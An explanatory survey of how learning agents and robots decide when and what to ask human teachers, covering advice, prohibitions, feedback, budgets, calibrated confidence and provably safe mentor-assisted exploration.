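# How learning agents ask human teachers for advice, prohibitions and negative feedback

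## What a learning agent can ask a human teacher

Interactive machine learning is a field of artificial intelligence research in which a person teaches a program as it learns. The *learner* may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, so long as its behaviour changes in response to what the person tells it. The *teacher* instructs the learner, corrects it or judges its work. In many systems the teacher decides when to comment. The learner can also ask the teacher a question, called a *query*, which takes the teacher some time to answer.

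### An agent at a chasm

Suppose an agent in a simple video game is at the edge of a chasm, with its goal on the far side. It can jump, walk forward, turn back or stand still. Jumping is best because it takes the agent across to the goal. If it walks forward, it falls into the chasm and dies. Turning back or standing still is harmless but wastes time. At first, the agent knows none of this.

The agent's situation, here "at the edge", is its *state*. After every *action* the environment returns a number, the *reward*, which might be +10 for reaching the far side, −100 for falling and −1 for a wasted step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In *reinforcement learning* the agent improves its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

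One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step the learner moves that estimate towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. The agent walks forward and falls. Nothing follows a fall, so the estimate for walking forward moves halfway from 0 to −100, to −50. A second fall lowers it to −75, so the agent learns to avoid the chasm by falling into it.

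The agent also has to keep trying things. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) describes the usual strategy, in which the learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but picks an action at random with a small probability ε. Without this *exploration*, an agent that had never tried jumping might never find out that jumping works. But with ε at 0.1 and four actions, an agent that already rates jumping highest still has a 2.5% chance of walking off the edge on each visit, and about a 64% chance of falling at least once in forty visits. Trial and error is slow as well as dangerous. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that an agent may need millions of training samples to play a video game well. A person who can see the chasm could spare the agent much of this with brief advice.

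### Asking instead of waiting

Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, use the term *active learning* for any situation in which an agent looks for data instead of waiting to receive it. This definition is broad enough to include a robot that decides where to drive next to complete its map. The definition that matters for teaching is the narrower one in *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022), in which the learner can query a teacher about some of the inputs it meets and uses its estimated confidence to decide which ones.

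The agent is expected to ask fewer questions because it skips those whose answers would change nothing. An agent that has crossed a flat meadow a hundred times gains little by asking about it again. When the agent reaches its first chasm, its estimates for all four actions are zero, so one answer could change how it ranks them.

Vandenhof's *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* treats a query as an ordinary action, available in every state with a fixed penalty. The agent at the chasm then has a fifth action, "ask", with a reward of, say, −2. On each step it can act on what it already believes, try something uncertain, or ask the teacher.

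Early active learning theory treated the source of answers as an oracle that was consistent and unbiased. Lopes and Montesano note that this changed once the answers came from human ratings and tags, which are biased and contradict one another. They also note that people can sometimes give other kinds of information more easily than the labels the algorithm was built to request.

### What the teacher can supply

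Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently, and they acknowledge it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) collected definitions of "advice" that range from suggesting an action when some condition holds to any external input the agent could use in its decisions. They also found that "feedback" means a judgment of an action in some papers and a statement of the right action in others.

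In their own taxonomy, a teacher who performs the task gives a *demonstration*, and anything the teacher can communicate without performing it is *advice*. They divide advice into general and contextual. General advice, such as "jump whenever you reach a chasm", makes sense by itself and can be given before learning begins. Contextual advice, such as "jump" said at the edge, is useless unless the learner connects it to its current state. Contextual advice is guidance if it concerns future actions and feedback if it concerns past ones. Feedback is evaluative if it only grades the action and corrective if it also gives the right one.

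From here on, "advice" has a narrower sense than in Najar and Chetouani: it means guidance about future actions, whether a recommendation, a warning or a prohibition, and it leaves feedback out. (Some researchers narrow the word further, to recommendations alone, as the designers of a Mario-playing agent did in an experiment described later.) At the chasm the possibilities look like this:

| Teacher's input | Usual timing | The learner's query | The answer at the chasm |
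|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Before the action | What should I do? | "Jump." |
| Warning | Before the action | What is likely to go badly? | "If you walk forward you will probably fall." |
| Prohibition | Before the action, often before training | What must I never do? | "Never enter the chasm." |
| Demonstration | Usually before the action | Can you show me? | The teacher takes the controls and jumps. |
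| Evaluation | During or after the action | Was that right? | "Bad", after the agent stands still. |
| Correction | After the action | What should I have done? | "You should have jumped." |
| Preference comparison | After the behaviours | Which of these is better? | The teacher picks the clip with the jump over the clip with the retreat. |

Each of these answers is incomplete. "Jump" identifies the best action but not which of the other three would kill the agent, which matters if the agent explores by trying an action at random. The warning lets the agent avoid the fatal action, but it can still stand at the edge indefinitely. "Bad" tells the agent that standing still was a mistake, but not which of the other three actions would have been better.

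A preference comparison shows only which of two clips of the agent's behaviour the teacher prefers. If the agent falls in both clips, the teacher can still pick one, and the learner cannot tell from that choice alone that both were failures. However, the method can work with few human judgements. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that show a person two clips, each one or two seconds long, where the number of judgements could be as low as 1% of the number of actions the agent took.

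Demonstration requires the most skill, because the teacher has to be able to do the task. Judging takes less skill, because a person can see whether the agent made a jump even if they couldn't time it themselves. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues report, agents trained by human evaluation did better at the task than their trainers did.

The timings in the table can vary. A teacher can comment on each moment in a recording of yesterday's run, and Najar and Chetouani's scheme still counts this as contextual advice even though the run is over. A teacher can also correct an action before the agent takes it. Torrey and Taylor tested a method in which the learner announces its next action and the teacher may replace it. If the agent announces "walk forward" at the chasm, the teacher can answer "jump" and prevent the fall. The teachers in their tests were trained programs, though Torrey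 and Taylor preferred methods that might also suit human students. The method requires an extra message from the learner, which they concede may not be convenient in every setting.

A teacher can also physically stop an action in progress. In the intervention method that Zhang and colleagues describe, a person supervises training and blocks catastrophic actions. The blocked cases then train a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe and takes over the blocking.

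### Warning, prohibition and negative feedback

A warning, a prohibition and *negative feedback* all mean "no", but they have different consequences for the learner, which show up when the chasm changes a little.

If there is gold worth +500 at the bottom, a learner that has received only the warning expects −100 for the fall and +500 for the gold. The total of +400 is more than the +10 for jumping, so it walks off the edge, which is the correct decision given its rewards. A warning predicts a bad outcome, which a large enough reward can outweigh, whereas a prohibition removes the option whatever the reward. Mathematically, a prohibition is a *constraint*, a limit that the policy must respect while it maximises reward.

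Suppose the chasm turns out to be knee-deep. One harmless step down is evidence against the teacher's warning, so a sensible learner revises its estimate of the danger. But it isn't evidence against a prohibition, because a prohibition is not a prediction. The teacher may have forbidden the step for a reason that never shows up in the agent's rewards, such as a bird nesting down there.

Unlike advice and prohibitions, negative feedback judges something the learner has already done or is doing. This is good enough when an action is slow or clumsy, since the learner can do better next time. But if an action is fatal, the learner will die before it learns to avoid it, unless the teacher responds before the action is complete. Negative feedback is also tied to one event. If the teacher says "bad" after the learner falls into a chasm, the learner has to generalise to avoid the next one, whereas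 "never enter a chasm" already covers it.

The literature often runs these together. Zhang and colleagues suggest viewing a blocked action as strong negative feedback, which would make the intervention method a special case of learning from evaluation with the praise left out. As a description of the data this is fair: a block and a "bad" both attach a minus sign to a state and an action. What the learner does with the minus sign is another matter. A classifier that vetoes the action treats it as a prohibition. But in one scheme that Najar and Chetouani review, the learner adds its model of the teacher's evaluations, Ĥ, to the reward R from the environment:

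R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

The weight β on the teacher's feedback shrinks during training. This is reasonable when the feedback is an evaluation, because measured results gradually replace the teacher's rough opinion. But if the teacher meant "never", the prohibition weakens as β shrinks. If there is gold in the chasm, the prohibition may fail from the start of training, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

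Najar and Chetouani sort the literature into six kinds of advice. Prohibitions fit fairly well under "general constraints", next to domain concepts and rules of thumb, but warnings fit worst because they have no class of their own. One could classify them as guidance, which in its strictest sense means suggesting a limited set of actions out of all the possible ones. "Don't walk forward" then becomes "jump, turn back or stand still", which is logically sound, but the learner no longer knows that the missing action was the deadly one.

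### Where the idea came from

In 1959, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told. Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure around 1980. In Najar and Chetouani's summary, the program first requests or receives advice, then encodes it, puts it into usable form, adds it to what it knows and finally judges how useful the advice was.

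The mathematical study of learning by asking questions owes much to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), in which a learner tries to identify an unknown set exactly by asking six kinds of question about it. In the paper's poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one pair and asks whether it belongs to the set, and the teacher answers yes or no. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a guess at the whole set, and the teacher must return a counterexample if the guess is wrong. In the other four kinds, the learner asks how a guessed set overlaps with the true one.

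The number of questions a learner needs can depend heavily on the kind of question it asks. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 possible moves is fatal. A learner that asks about each move in turn may need 1,023 questions to find it. Angluin proved that equivalence queries and two of the other kinds do no better in the worst case, as long as each question concerns a single item. With a *superset query*, the learner in effect asks whether any move other than this one is fatal. If the teacher has to back up the answer with a counterexample, one such question is enough to identify the fatal move. Angluin thought it reasonable to ask human experts to classify cases, but perhaps unreasonable to expect correct answers about whole rules. Asking about cases can also be difficult, because a program that wants a radiologist's opinion on a particular sort of tumour may be unable to produce the X-ray.

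Reinforcement learning agents began taking advice in the 1990s. Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* describes a system in which a person watches the learner, decides when to give advice, and occasionally makes a suggestion in a simple programming language. The system inserts the suggestion directly into the agent's utility function, its estimate of how good actions are, and later experience refines it. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) reports that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward, at whatever stage of training it was given.

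In his dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Jeffery Clouse (1996) combined trial and error with help that the learner could ask for. According to Torrey and Taylor, he approximated the learner's confidence in a state by the gap between the highest and lowest action values there, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a). When the agent first reaches the chasm, the gap is zero, which is a good reason to ask. A weakness of this measure is that the gap is also small in a meadow that the agent knows well, where no action matters much.

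## When asking is worth the cost

In decision theory, an answer's *value of information* is the expected value of the learner's best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the learner's best action now. The learner should ask if this difference outweighs the drawbacks of asking, which include taking up the teacher's time and the risk that a teacher who gets too many questions stops answering them carefully.

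### Pricing an answer

Suppose a learner has to choose between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. B's average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so a learner that can't ask should take A.

Now add a teacher who knows how B will turn out. Nine times in ten the teacher says that B is fine, and the learner collects 10. One time in ten the teacher warns against B, and the learner takes A and collects 1. The average is now 9.1. Without the teacher it was 1, so the answer is worth 8.1, and the learner should ask if the query costs less than that. In symbols, where U is the payoff, a is an action and o is the teacher's answer:

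Value of information = E_o [ max_a E(U | a, o) ] − max_a E(U | a)

Real teachers make mistakes, which makes their answers less valuable. Suppose the teacher judges B correctly only 90% of the time, whether B is good or bad. A learner that follows this advice gains 10 in 81% of cases, loses 100 in 1% and chooses A in the other 18%. That averages 7.28, so the answer is worth 6.28. If the teacher's accuracy drops below about 55%, the answer is worth nothing, because A is the better choice even when the teacher approves B.

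Sometimes the learner can find out for itself. Suppose it will face this choice a hundred times, and B is either good every time or bad every time. Trying B once shows which, as reliably as a perfect answer would. That first attempt yields −1 on average, while asking first yields 9.1 minus the cost of the query. Asking is therefore better than experimenting only if the query costs less than 10.1, however many rounds remain. This assumes that the learner can still act on what it found out after the first attempt.

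The harder problem is that the learner calculates all of this from its own beliefs, so a learner that is confidently wrong undervalues the answers it needs most. Suppose it believes that B fails once in a thousand times, when B actually fails one time in ten. It estimates B's average reward at 9.89, and a perfect answer would raise that to only 9.99. The gain of 0.1 is less than the 2 it would lose by asking, so it takes B without a query.

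### Asking below a confidence threshold

The learner can rarely do the full calculation outside small examples, because it would have to consider every possible answer and everything it might do afterwards. Lopes and Montesano describe the general problem as finding the exploration policy that gives the best learned model at the lowest cost. They note that this is generally intractable, so practical systems use simpler rules.

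One approach is to ask whenever confidence is low. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) applies this to a simulated driving task, where the learner starts from scratch and copies a teacher's demonstrations. In each state, a classifier proposes an action with a confidence score. The learner acts alone if its confidence is above a threshold and the state is close enough to one the teacher has demonstrated. Otherwise it pauses and asks the teacher for the right action, adds the answer to its training data, retrains the classifier and recalculates the thresholds. The confidence threshold starts at infinity, so the teacher makes every decision at first.

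The agent needs the distance test because a classifier can be most confident where it has the least data. Chernova and Veloso give the example of training points arranged in a ring, where many classifiers would be most confident in the empty middle. In their trials, they counted a state as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest demonstration was more than three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour.

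A learner using these tests needed fewer demonstrations than one whose teacher chose what to demonstrate. It still made mistakes, and Chernova and Veloso found that the final policy depended heavily on the teacher's ability to correct them. A confidently wrong learner that passes both tests doesn't ask for help, so someone else has to notice the error.

Low confidence can also be a poor reason to ask. Suppose the teacher brakes for cyclists whom the learner's sensors cannot detect. The learner sees the teacher sometimes brake and sometimes accelerate in what looks like the same state, so its confidence there will stay low however often it asks. The rule also doesn't account for what is at stake. In the example above, an answer was worth 8.1 even though the learner was 90% sure that B was good. The learner also has to be able to pause while it waits for the teacher, which a real car on a motorway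 can't do.

### Spending an advice budget

A budget limits the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. In Torrey and Taylor's original framework, the teacher holds the budget and decides when to give advice. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two of the rules for using it. With *early advising*, the teacher gives advice in every state until the budget runs out, on the theory that early states matter most. With *importance advising*, the teacher gives advice only in states whose importance exceeds a threshold.

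Importance here is Clouse's gap between the highest and lowest action values, calculated from the teacher's estimates instead of the learner's. A trained teacher at the chasm might value jumping at +10 and walking forward at −100, a gap of 110, which makes this a good place to give advice. A new learner's own gap there is still zero. The value of an answer depends on how much the decision matters and whether the learner already knows what to do, but the teacher can judge only the first and the learner only the second. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes later versions of the framework in which the learner starts the exchange, or the two sides start it jointly.

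When the learner controls the advice budget, it needs a rule for when to ask. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) sets out several. The learner can ask at every step until it has no questions left, ask at random, ask with a probability that rises with its uncertainty, or ask when a situation is novel. Asking at every step works well if the hard decisions come early. But if a learner with five questions has to cross a large meadow to reach a chasm, it will have none left when it gets there.

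A learner can also save questions by reusing the teacher's earlier answers when the same problem comes up again. In the framework from *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner can ask the teacher, consult a model of the teacher built from earlier answers, or follow its own policy. It chooses based on uncertainty, although the paper notes that it could use value of information instead. The model of the teacher only estimates what the teacher would say, and the estimate can be bad in a state unlike those the teacher has advised on.

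A fixed budget reflects the cost of asking only crudely. With a budget of five, an agent can ask five questions without penalty but can't ask a sixth. *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (2020) instead proposes a penalty based on the actual cost of giving feedback, similar to the fixed penalty for Vandenhof's "ask" action.

### Calibrated sets of actions

A learner with a confidence score of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that use a language model to plan their next step. In its method, KnowNo, the model scores several candidate steps. A statistical technique called *conformal prediction* then selects a set of candidates that contains a correct step with a probability chosen by the designers. The robot carries out the step if the set contains only one, and asks a person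 to choose if it contains several.

The calibration works roughly as follows. Suppose the designers want the set to include the right step at least 90% of the time. They collect 99 practice situations where they know the right step, check how the model scored that step in each, and find the cutoff that 90 of the 99 scores reach, say 0.25. The robot then keeps every candidate step that scores at least 0.25. If it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the model might give 0.5 to the plastic one and 0.4 to the metal one. Both pass, so the robot asks. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.05, it would go ahead with the plastic bowl.

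This partly corrects for overconfidence. If the model is often confidently wrong in the practice situations, the right steps get low scores, the cutoff falls, the sets grow and the robot asks more. But the guarantee holds only if new situations are drawn from the same source as the practice ones. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot that is right 90% of the time overall could still be wrong every time there is metal near the microwave. The calculation treats those errors the same as harmless ones.

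### Advice on request and advice fixed in advance

A teacher could avoid all these questions by writing down good rules before training starts. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, compared that approach with giving advice on request. One of their test games was a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. They gave the learner a seemingly harmless rule to go up whenever it was on a ladder, which they implemented by inflating its estimate of the value of going up. The learner then began climbing down ladders so that it could climb up them again.

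In the requested version, the learner finishes a round of training, plays the game and picks the state in which its policy is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is highest when the policy gives every action the same probability. A teacher then names the best action for that state and can add the condition that makes it best. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the advice might be to move up because oxygen is low. The learner can then apply the advice whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen. The learner could ask only three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest.

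Golivand and colleagues checked what the learner had learned by comparing its policy with a short list of rules for good play written by the language model GPT-5. The table gives the share of those rules that the policy satisfied.

| Help given to the learner | Kangaroo, no threats | Kangaroo with a monkey | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Extra rewards | 100% | 25% | Not tested |
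| Fixed rule | 100% | 25% | Not tested |
| Fixed rule and extra rewards | 67% | 25% | Not tested |
| Requested advice, action only | Not tested | 75% | 44% |
| Requested advice, action and condition | Not tested | 100% | 75% |

The gains from requested advice are large, but each rule in the monkey game is worth 25 percentage points, so the jump from 25% to 100% amounts to three rules. Fixed advice lowered the score only when combined with extra rewards, and only in the game without threats, where nobody tested requested advice. The ladder problem is also partly due to how the rule entered the learner's value estimates. Requested advice also raises the value of the recommended action, but the learner follows the advice only some of the time and can overrule it.

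The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from asking, because no group received the same three or five pieces of advice at random moments. Advice with a condition attached contains more information than an action alone, whether or not the learner asks for it. The result supports giving specific advice about states where the learner is struggling, and uncertainty seems to be a decent way to find those states in these games.

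### Irreversible mistakes

All of these rules tolerate some errors. A learner that asks too little does badly until somebody corrects it or it learns from the result. These rules fail when a single error ends the attempt.

Some states are irreversible for the learner but not for a person who can help. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents PAINT, an algorithm that learns to recognise and avoid states it can't get out of, and requests an intervention once it is in one. This is sensible for a robot that has knocked its tools off the table, since a person can pick them up, but the request comes too late if the robot has driven off a cliff. PAINT still needs thousands of labels that mark states as reversible or irreversible.

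*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the harder problem with two tiny worlds. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In the second, the actions swap roles. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, and no algorithm does well in both. Standard methods that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. Theorists had usually avoided the difficulty by assuming there are no traps or by returning the learner to the start after each episode.

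Kosoy instead lets the learner delegate a step to an advisor, who acts in its place while the learner watches. The assumptions are specific:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions.
- The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them is true.
- The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action.

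The learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each step, it checks the proposed action against every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the learner delegates to the advisor. If the advisor could take the action under all of them, the action is safe, because the advisor never does anything fatal.

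Kosoy proved that the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, approaches zero as the planning horizon grows. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon, which is 10 for 10,000 steps and 100 for 100 million, although the full bound multiplies these figures by a factor that rises steeply with the number of hypotheses. The learner can also end up performing much better than its advisor. In a world with no traps, an advisor who acts completely at random would meet the requirements, and a learner that delegated every step to it would learn nothing useful.

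The finite list is the main weakness, since nobody can write down every way a patient might respond to surgery. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list, which can be broad enough to include every world a computer could simulate. The learner takes its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy that does best when each policy is judged by its worst case across those models.

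The setting of β determines which unlikely disasters the learner considers. In the example with A and B, the learner assigns probability 0.9 to a model in which B yields 10 and 0.1 to one in which B yields −100. If β is 0.95, it must consider both models, so the worst case for B is −100 and it takes A. If β is 0.8, it needs to consider only the first model, so it takes B.

A learner this cautious would never try anything new, so it has a mentor who can act for it. At each step it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. In the example, it would often estimate that the mentor would collect 10 from B, while its own caution limits it to 1 from A, so it has good reason to ask.

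Cohen and Hutter proved that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also proved that, for a very broad class of events, designers can set β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the learner never causes an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to specify the event or even think of it. The mentor might still cause it, though, and the guarantee no longer applies after that.

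They prefer a mentor who acts to one who watches and intervenes, because a person might fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, but is unlikely to choose that same series by accident. The algorithm is too general to run in practice, because updating beliefs over so many models is intractable.

The performance result is also weaker than it sounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that guarantees of this kind compare the learner with the mentor starting from the learner's current state. A learner that has ruined everything still satisfies the guarantee, because the mentor could do no better from that state. Cohen and Hutter's scheme therefore has to rely on the precedent result for protection against ruin.

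### How often a safe learner has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. It never sees the payoffs, only the mentor's action when it asks. They assume *local generalisation*, meaning that using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

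They first proved that this is not enough. In the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose a line is divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help with the next. A learner that has asked about only a few sections has to guess in the rest, and guesses wrong half the time. With L equal to 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But over a million rounds the learner makes about 500,000 wrong guesses, and the chance of surviving them all is about four in a million.

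So the mentor's behaviour needs some pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes are harmless. Their algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy, occasionally checks the policies against the mentor, and lowers the weight of those that disagree. This limits how often it is wrong. Before taking an action, it also asks for help when the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor has chosen that action. This limits how dangerous each error can be. With both safeguards, the extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of asking both go to zero over long horizons.

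A learner could satisfy this by staying safe and achieving nothing, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether it could also earn high reward. The 2025 paper shows that it can. Its learner is compared with a mentor who starts in the same place but acts independently, so falling into a trap that the mentor avoids counts against the learner for the rest of the run. Unlike Kosoy's learner, it can handle infinitely many states and doesn't need to see any state twice. However, it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's learner can outperform a mediocre one.

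A learner that asks "rarely" can still ask a lot of questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on queries over T rounds grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, the bound over a million rounds is about 32,000 queries for n = 1, or 3% of rounds. It is about 530,000 for n = 10 and 930,000 for n = 100, where the mentor could have to answer questions in 93% of rounds. The bound is this high because the learner must cover the whole space of situations with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a set of recorded examples could reduce the number considerably.

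They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how far a new situation is from the old ones, because a learner that mistakes a new danger for something familiar won't ask for help. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains an open problem in machine learning.

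## Which kind of question to ask

A learner that has decided to ask still has to choose its question. In *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012), people taught a robot to recognise toys made of two stacked pieces, such as a "house" and a "snowman". Suppose each piece has a colour, a shape and a size, and the teacher has shown the robot one house. Each of the toy's six features could be essential or irrelevant, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules for what counts as a house. The robot's next question determines how many of these rules it can discard.

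### Four questions about a toy house

The robot could present a new case for the teacher to classify (a *label query*) or ask whether some property matters (a *feature query*). It could also ask for a demonstration or a preference comparison.

| Query | What the teacher sees or hears | Rules left after the answer | What the teacher has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A copy of the house with a different-coloured top. "Is this a house?" | 32 | Say yes or no |
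| Feature | "Does the colour of the top matter?" | 32 | Know the rule well enough to state part of it |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me another house?" | 8 if the new house differs in three features, 64 if it is an exact copy | Build a toy, and think of a useful one |
| Preference comparison | One copy with a different-coloured top and one with a different-sized base. "Which is more like a house?" | 48 | Pick one, even if both are houses or neither is |

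The label query matches the feature query only if the robot can find a top piece that differs in colour alone. If the closest available piece differs in colour and shape, "yes" leaves 16 rules but "no" leaves 48, because the robot can't tell which change made it no longer a house. Cakmak points out that a feature query directly gets information that would otherwise take several labelled examples. But a person who recognises a house on sight may not be able to say whether the colour of the roof matters, so Angluin's doubt about asking experts for whole rules applies here in a milder form.

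With a demonstration, the teacher controls how much the robot learns. The comparison does worst in this example because, if the teacher picks the toy with the odd-coloured top, the robot can discard only the 16 rules under which the colour of the top matters and the size of the base doesn't. Comparisons are more useful when the answer is a matter of degree, such as how fast a robot should move, where no single case is right or wrong.

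Some questions work only for certain kinds of task. An agent in a video game can ask "What should I do now?" and a person can answer "jump". A robot arm moves continuously, so the answer would have to be a tiny change in position and angle that also fits the rest of the movement, which Cakmak considers infeasible for a person to give. For such tasks she proposes label, demonstration and feature queries, because they concern movements at a scale people find meaningful.

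### How people answered a robot's questions

Cakmak's robot, Simon, learned four toys from each of 24 people. For each label query, Simon asked the teacher to swap the top or bottom piece for another one, and the teacher then said whether the result was an example of the toy. Teachers could ignore the request.

| When Simon asked | Teachers who conveyed the exact rule | Average time | Queries the teachers answered |
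|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 of 24 | 6.8 minutes | None asked |
| At every turn | 24 of 24 | 5.5 minutes | 79% |
| When a query seemed more useful than the teacher's next example | 23 of 24 | 5.7 minutes | 69% |
| When the teacher invited a question | 20 of 24 | 6.3 minutes | 66% |

Without questions, people lost track of which cases they had covered. They estimated Simon's accuracy at 88% when it was 78%, so many stopped teaching too early. Part of the improvement could be due to practice, because every teacher did the session without questions first. Each condition also always used the same toy. But practice alone is unlikely to explain a rise in the success rate from a quarter to 100%.

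People also disliked some of the questioning. One said that constant queries "turned my brain off", and another found them annoying. When choosing between the two versions in which Simon asked less often, two-thirds preferred the one where they invited the questions themselves.

Teachers were good at spotting uninformative queries. Simon could request only one swap at a time, so before asking about a toy it couldn't classify, it sometimes asked about one it already could. In the condition where Simon asked selectively, teachers declined 83% of these uninformative queries but only 13% of the informative ones. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) notes that questions chosen to be informative can still seem arbitrary and misleading to the people watching. Cakmak suggests that teachers may refuse even a useful query if it doesn't fit the order in which they planned to teach.

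### Why the best question can be hard to answer

Counting discarded rules assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake. *Expected information gain* drops that assumption. It measures how much an answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty on average, in bits, where one bit is the answer to an even yes-or-no question. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two uncertainties:

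Information gain = H(q) − E_ω [ H(q | ω) ]

q is the teacher's answer and ω is what the teacher wants. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the teacher will say. The second is the teacher's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over everything the teacher might want. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the teacher finds obvious.

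Their example is a household robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate. To put numbers on it, suppose the user's ideal speed is either 2 or 8 metres per second, with equal probability, and that each metre per second away from the ideal costs one unit of reward. A standard model of human choice gives the probability of picking the first of two options, where R₁ and R₂ are their rewards:

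P(first) = exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

The robot can show the user two reaches at nearly the same speed or two that differ noticeably.

| | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 3.5 or 6.5 m/s? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward to the user | 0.2 | 3 |
| Chance that the user picks the speed closer to the ideal | 55% | 95% |
| Learner's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| User's own uncertainty | 0.993 bits | 0.275 bits |
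| Information gain | 0.007 bits | 0.725 bits |

Both questions divide the possibilities at 5 metres per second, so a user who never made mistakes would provide one bit of information by answering either. A real user can hardly tell 4.9 from 5.1, so the wider comparison gives about a hundred times as much information.

A learner that considers only its own uncertainty would rate the two questions equally. Bıyık and colleagues show that *volume removal*, a popular method that picks the query expected to eliminate the most hypotheses, has this flaw. They prove that a query made up of identical options gets the highest possible score, even though the answer reveals nothing. The method had worked in practice because the optimisation usually got stuck on some other query first. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also describes this flaw and attributes it to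 the method ignoring the human's ability to answer.

Being easy to answer isn't enough either. If the robot asks whether to put the plate down gently or smash it, the user will answer at once, but the robot could already predict the answer. Both terms are therefore close to zero, and so is the gain.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on 15 people with simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also saw the final behaviour and preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. The groups were small, and the method depends on a model of human choice that may be wrong for a particular user.

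As with value of information, the learner should stop asking once no question is worth the burden of asking it. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal for a learner that picks questions by information gain. If the burden is set at 0.1 bits, the robot should ask about 3.5 and 6.5 but not about 4.9 and 5.1.

### Comparing a demonstration with a comparison

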